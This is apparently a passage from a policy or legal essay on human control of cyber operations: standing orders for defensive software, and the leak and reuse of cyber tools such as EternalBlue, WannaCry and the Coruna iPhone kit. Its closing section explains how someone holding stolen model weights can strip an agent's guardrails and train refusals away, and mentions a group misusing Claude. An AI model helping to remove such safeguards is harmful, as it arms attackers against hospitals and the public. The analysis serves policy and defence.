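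The hardest case for Stroppa is a flood of traffic that fills the defender's connection, because the defender cannot block traffic that has already filled it. Disabling the server that directs the flood might then be the only quick remedy, though the defender can first ask its provider to filter the traffic upstream. According to Stroppa, a 2012 American presidential directive similarly required officials to consider law enforcement and passive defence before active measures. If all of that fails, the flood will probably last long enough for a person to decide whether to disable the server.

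Work's argument is therefore convincing for most defensive actions inside one's own network, and Stroppa's for attacks outside it.

### Standing authorisation

A commander can authorise a short list of reversible actions in advance, instead of approving every action or none. Rules of engagement already give armed forces a way to issue such orders. NATO defines these rules as directives on when, how and how far forces may use force or act in ways that could seem provocative. Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that they can work for autonomous weapons and cyber operations, though he expects that some rules will eventually have to address a particular weapon instead of its operator. He does not think the rules cover antivirus software that deals with malware spreading at random, since civilians defend themselves in the same way.

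For a base with 5,000 office computers, a standing order might allow the defensive software to:

- block traffic that matches a known attack for up to one hour;
- disconnect up to 20 office computers in any hour, but never a machine on a protected list;
- lock an account that an intruder seems to have stolen until its owner has confirmed a new password in person.

The software would report each action to a duty officer, who could reverse it. The order would expire after 30 days, or earlier if the network changed, so that somebody would have to update the protected list.

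The cap matters most when the software misjudges many computers at the same time. If a faulty update made all 5,000 computers look infected, the software would disconnect 20 and then need the officer's approval to disconnect more. The same cap would be dangerous if a real worm infected 300 computers in ten minutes, because 280 would stay connected until the officer responded. A commander can set a higher cap for computers that nobody urgently needs and a lower one for those that support other services.

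Supporters of automatic defence often compare it with the guns that protect warships from missiles, such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper. The crew switch the gun on when they expect an attack, and it then fires faster than anyone could give an order. Boddens Hosang points out that people do not always watch such systems in real time. Once the gun has fired, the operator can only shut it down to prevent further shots. He treats this as oversight, which is different from actual control.

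The comparison with a ship's anti-missile gun supports a standing order for a defender's own network. In both cases, a person decides in advance when the system may act and against what, and can switch it off afterwards. The comparison does not support striking back, because the gun shoots at the incoming missile, not at the ship or country that launched it. The gun also has an easier task, because an object flying towards a ship at great speed is unlikely to be anything but a missile. Malicious traffic can look like an ordinary login, and the computer that sends it may belong to a hospital.

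A standing order counts as human control only if somebody could reasonably foresee what it allows. That is plausible if the order only allows disconnecting 20 office computers. But after a damaging attack, commanders will be tempted to add more powerful actions to the order, and each addition may seem small compared with what the enemy has just done. The order should therefore state that no amendment can extend it beyond the defender's own network, so that acting on outside machines requires a separate decision.

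## Leaked, stolen and reused cyber tools

A standing order limits what a commander's own software may do, but it does not bind anyone else who gets a copy. A missile is destroyed when it hits, but someone can copy a cyber tool from the owner's storage, the machine it attacked or network traffic. Like the original, the copy works until the maker of the targeted software fixes the flaw it exploits. The owner may not notice the copying, because the original is still there.

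An owner can lose a tool in three ways:

- someone steals or leaks it from storage;
- a victim or an onlooker captures it while the owner is using it;
- an insider who is allowed to handle it sells it.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The most damaging known loss began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacked the Equation Group. According to SecurityWeek, the US National Security Agency (NSA) is widely believed to sponsor the Equation Group. The Shadow Brokers published samples of the Equation Group's tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. In April 2017 they released a large final collection for free, including EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. The only evidence of a hack is the Shadow Brokers' own claim, and an insider could have supplied the tools instead.

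The ransomware WannaCry, which encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them, appeared on 12 May 2017. Its makers had built in EternalBlue, so it could spread from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but many computers still lacked it.

Estimates of WannaCry's reach differ widely. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Davis, in *WannaCry hackers just getting started, former federal CISO says*, reported a conservative estimate of about 300,000 and a higher one of 1 to 2 million from Salim Neino, head of the security company Kryptos Logic. The company had unusually good data because it received connections from infected machines, but it also sells protection against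 such attacks.

WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, although it was not aimed at the NHS. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and had to work with pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals diverted emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500.

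The National Audit Office also found that the health service could have protected itself. Every infected NHS organisation had Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and in March and April the service's technology body had sent urgent warnings to install patches.

The researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry's encryption largely by chance, and MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is his account of it. TechCentral reports that he found an unregistered domain name in WannaCry's code and bought it for £8.50 to track the infections. WannaCry tried to contact this domain before encrypting a computer, and went ahead only if the domain did not exist. Once Hutchins owned it, new infections shut themselves down.

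This happened on the evening of the first day. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes WannaCry reached early, before the purchase. A few more hours of spread might therefore have made the damage much worse.

Buying the domain did not fix the flaw or prevent new versions. By 15 May Check Point Research had identified a sample that checked a different domain, which the company also registered (*WannaCry*, 2017). Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported* reports that the largest attack Kryptos Logic blocked began on 8 June at a hospital on the American east coast. Later that month NotPetya spread, partly through the same exploit.

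Any limits the NSA had placed on EternalBlue, such as approvals and lists of permitted targets, applied only to its own operators and not to the people who used the exploit to build WannaCry. WannaCry's only off switch was in the code its builders wrote, and Hutchins triggered it without knowing what it was.

### Buckeye and the captured tools

At least one other group used an Equation Group tool before the Shadow Brokers leaked it. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, describes how the espionage group of that name used a variant of the DoublePulsar backdoor against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not announce themselves until August 2016 and did not release DoublePulsar until April 2017, so the group must have got it some other way.

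Symantec thinks Buckeye most likely rebuilt the tools from network traffic, perhaps recorded during an Equation Group attack. Two details support this. Buckeye's variant seemed newer than the leaked one, and Buckeye never used the framework with which the Equation Group managed its tools, which suggests it had obtained only some of them. Symantec thinks the evidence for theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider is weaker, but it rules out neither.

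CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019), a memo from the European Union's computer emergency team, says only that the group, which it describes as Chinese, "may have used" the tool. According to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec had never seen a group recover unknown exploits used against it and turn them on others. The case is therefore good evidence that a target can capture a tool used against it, but not that this is common.

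Buckeye also improved what it had by combining one of the Windows flaws that the American tools exploited with another that Microsoft did not yet know about. Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, but someone kept using its version until at least September 2018. If Buckeye did work from recorded traffic, the Equation Group could not have prevented the copying by having its tool delete itself from the target.

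### Exploits for sale in 2025 and 2026

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops surveillance tools for the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports his February 2026 sentence. Prosecutors said he sold the tools for up to $4 million, and he admitted the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

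The contracts also included regular payments for "follow-on support". An exploit may stop working after a software update, so a buyer who has only the code may need someone who understands it.

Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. MeriTalk quotes the US Treasury as saying that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. A prosecutor said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but this statement doesn't show that any buyer used them that way.

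An iPhone case shows how the choice of victims can change as an exploit passes from one user to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones, and three successive users in 2025:

- In February a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it in highly targeted operations.
- In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users from one location.
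- At the end of the year a group operating from China and seeking money put the whole kit on fake financial websites. These attacked visitors with vulnerable iPhones wherever they were, and the payload searched for bank details and cryptocurrency.

Google says it is "unclear" how the Coruna kit spread, but thinks its spread points to an active market in second-hand exploits. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026), a briefing from a mobile security company, attributes the kit to the United States and says that it was later leaked or stolen and resold. This is one company's claim, and Google's report does not name the developer. Coruna is strong evidence that exploits change hands, but it remains uncertain whether the kit was stolen, captured or sold by an insider.

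This may not be an isolated case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups have used another set of iPhone exploits since at least November 2025.

### Custody or human control

People disagree about whether the leak or theft of a cyber tool is a failure of human control. On one view, human control concerns a person's own use of force, while keeping weapons away from others is a matter of custody and selling them is a matter for arms transfer rules.

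The ICRC's 2019 report fits this view fairly well. It discusses the spread of cyber tools in its pages on cyber operations and human control in those on autonomous weapons. It places the legal duties on those who "plan, decide on, and carry out" military operations, and a thief who uses a stolen exploit is carrying out a different operation.

On the opposing view, foreseeable reuse counts as an effect of using a cyber tool. The same report says that people and warring parties remain responsible for the effects of any program they use, and warns that outsiders may repurpose a tool once someone has used it. If attackers have to consider indirect harm they could reasonably foresee, it is fair to ask why they should be allowed to ignore harm from reuse.

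Suppose that on 3 March a commander orders an attack on a server that runs an enemy radar network. Operators checked the target that morning, and they can stop the tool at any time. The tool disables the server for six hours, as ordered, enters no other machine, and then deletes itself. But an enemy technician records the traffic and extracts the exploit the next day. By May a criminal gang has a copy and uses it to encrypt the records of 20 hospitals.

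Supporters of the custody view can say that the commander had complete control over the attack on 3 March and that nothing the gang did in May can change that, just as an army does not lose control of a battle because a robber later picks up a rifle that a soldier dropped. If later reuse counted, nobody could ever say whether an operation had been under control, because someone might reuse the tool ten years later. Supporters can also argue that the gang itself decided to attack hospitals.

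The comparison with a rifle is imperfect, because a soldier can fire a rifle without handing it to the enemy, whereas this commander could not attack the server without sending the exploit into the enemy's network. The commander could have known this on 3 March, and could also have known what kind of machine the exploit works on. That matters a great deal, because an exploit for Windows can be used against almost any hospital, while one for a radar program that nobody else runs is of little use against hospitals.

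The best answer is that the commander controlled the attack but should have considered the risk of capture before ordering it. If both exploits would have disabled the server, the commander had good reason to prefer the one that works only on radar systems, given the duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm. The case for holding the commander responsible for the gang's attacks is much weaker, because a law that held the first user of a tool responsible for every later crime committed with it would require forecasts that nobody can make.

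This reasoning does not extend to tools stolen from storage or sold by an insider, because nobody has used force at that point and there is no attack to control. If the Shadow Brokers took EternalBlue from a storage server, WannaCry resulted from a failure to secure the tool, not from a failure of human control over an operation. It still harmed more civilians than most cyber operations that go wrong, so a government that supervises its operations carefully but stores its tools badly has dealt with only part of the danger.

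Governments already treat insiders' sale of cyber tools as a problem of custody and transfer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that the United States sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, in February 2026. It also mentions the Pall Mall Process, an agreement on commercial hacking tools that 25 countries joined in 2024. Zelenyuk has apparently founded a company in the United Arab Emirates to get around the sanctions. Unlike physical weapons, exploits can also be sent across borders in encrypted messages.

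### Countermeasures and their limits

No single measure protects a tool against all three kinds of loss.

| Measure | Theft or leak from storage | Capture during use | Sale by an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payload only the target can unlock | Helps if the thief gets only locked copies | Keeps bystanders from using the payload, but not the target's owner | Hardly helps, since an insider may have the unlocked version |
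| Withholding rare exploits | Does not help | Works as long as the exploit stays unused | Does not help |
| Telling the vendor about the flaw | Works on patched machines | Works on patched machines | Works on patched machines |
| Storage security | Works if outsiders cannot get in | Does not help | Helps if no single person can take everything |

#### Payloads that only the target can unlock

An ordinary check for the intended target, like Stuxnet's, leaves the payload readable, so a skilled programmer who captures a copy can study it and may be able to remove the check.

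A locked payload is encrypted, and the tool computes the key from features of the target, such as a serial number. On any other machine it computes the wrong key and the payload stays unreadable. This works only if the features are hard to guess. If there are 10 million possible serial numbers and an analyst's computer can try a million a second, it will find the right one within ten seconds. If the key also depends on a second, independent feature with 10 million possible values, the search could take about three years.

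Locking a payload to its target machine works less well against the victim than against bystanders, because the victim has the machine and does not have to guess what unlocks the payload. The victim is also the enemy most likely to be investigating.

It also does not protect the exploit used to break in, because the exploit has to work before the tool can examine the machine. WannaCry's makers needed only the exploit and supplied their own payload. In Coruna, the exploits that first broke into the phone arrived unencrypted. Later parts were encrypted, but Google Threat Intelligence Group recovered those too.

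#### Withholding rare exploits

Operators can save an exploit that nobody else knows for the targets that justify the risk, and use stolen passwords or known flaws for the rest. Suppose each use carries a 5 per cent chance of capture, independently of the others. After ten uses, the chance that someone has captured the exploit is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent

A commander planning one operation sees only a 5 per cent risk, so someone at a higher level has to decide how often the force may use a particular exploit.

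Saving an exploit also means storing it for longer. If the chance of theft is 5 per cent a year, ten years in storage carry the same 40 per cent risk as ten uses. Meanwhile, the software's maker cannot repair a flaw it does not know about, and someone else may discover it.

#### Telling the vendor

Reporting the flaw to the software's maker is the only measure in the table that still works after a tool has leaked or been stolen. Once a company such as Microsoft or Apple releases a patch, the exploit no longer works on any computer or phone with the patch installed, no matter who has a copy.

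Intelligence agencies are reluctant to disclose software flaws because the government loses its own access once the vendor fixes them. They can argue that a flaw in an enemy's air-defence software endangers few people at home. That argument is much weaker for a flaw in Windows, which hospitals everywhere use.

Even an agency that had good reasons to keep a flaw secret should reconsider after a theft. Seven months passed between the Shadow Brokers' first announcement and Microsoft's patch, and only two between the patch and WannaCry. An owner who suspects a theft can give the public more time to patch by warning the vendor at once, before knowing exactly what was stolen.

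Patches also reach people slowly. The infected NHS organisations had two months to install the patch for EternalBlue. In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the flaws that Coruna exploits, and attackers were still using that flaw at the end of 2025. Publishing a patch may even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find what changed.

#### Securing storage

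An agency can keep its tools on machines with no outside connection, store an exploit separately from the instructions for using it, and require two people to approve each copy. It can also make each authorised copy slightly different so that investigators can tell who received a leaked copy, though this does not undo the leak.

Williams was the general manager, and rules that depend on a manager's approval offer little protection against that manager. Strict separation also makes the tool harder to test, because developers cannot see one another's work. A force that needs an exploit within an hour may not be able to wait for two signatures. Even perfect storage cannot protect a tool from capture once it is in use.

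### When the asset is an AI agent

Some software can produce new exploits. Vignard described an early form in 2017, called automatic exploit generation, in which a program searches for flaws and writes working exploits for them. A stolen copy of EternalBlue gives the thief one way into unpatched Windows computers, but a thief with a capable AI agent may be able to find new ways in after each patch.

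The most valuable part of an autonomous cyber agent is usually its model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Reporting a flaw to a software vendor does not make stolen weights useless, because the model can look for another flaw. The weights lose value over time as defenders use newer models to find and repair flaws first, but nobody can make them useless on a chosen date.

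A thief may also be able to remove the owner's restrictions. Target lists, filters and approval steps usually run in ordinary programs around the model, and a thief can run the model without them. Training can also teach the model to refuse certain requests, but someone with the weights can train it further until it complies. The new user may not need to understand exploits as well as Williams's customers did, because the agent may be able to provide follow-on support itself.

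The size of a large model's weights makes them slow to steal, and a thief needs expensive computers to run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a thief could send out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the owner limits all outgoing traffic from the storage network to one megabit a second, the theft takes about 93 days, which leaves much more time to notice it. The same limit does little to protect a one-megabyte exploit, which could be sent out in eight seconds. It also does not stop an insider from copying the weights to a disk, and smaller models are easier to steal.

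Criminals or spies can also misuse an agent without stealing it. The GTG-1002 group used Claude through Anthropic's own service, so the company could observe the requests and cut off access. It could do neither if someone ran stolen weights on their own computers.

Where the model runs determines what an enemy can capture during an operation. If the software in the target network only relays instructions from a model on the attacker's servers, the enemy may recover that software and a record of its methods, but not the weights. An agent on an isolated network has to carry its model with it. Anyone who captures it may get a complete agent, which they can give a new goal in ordinary language.
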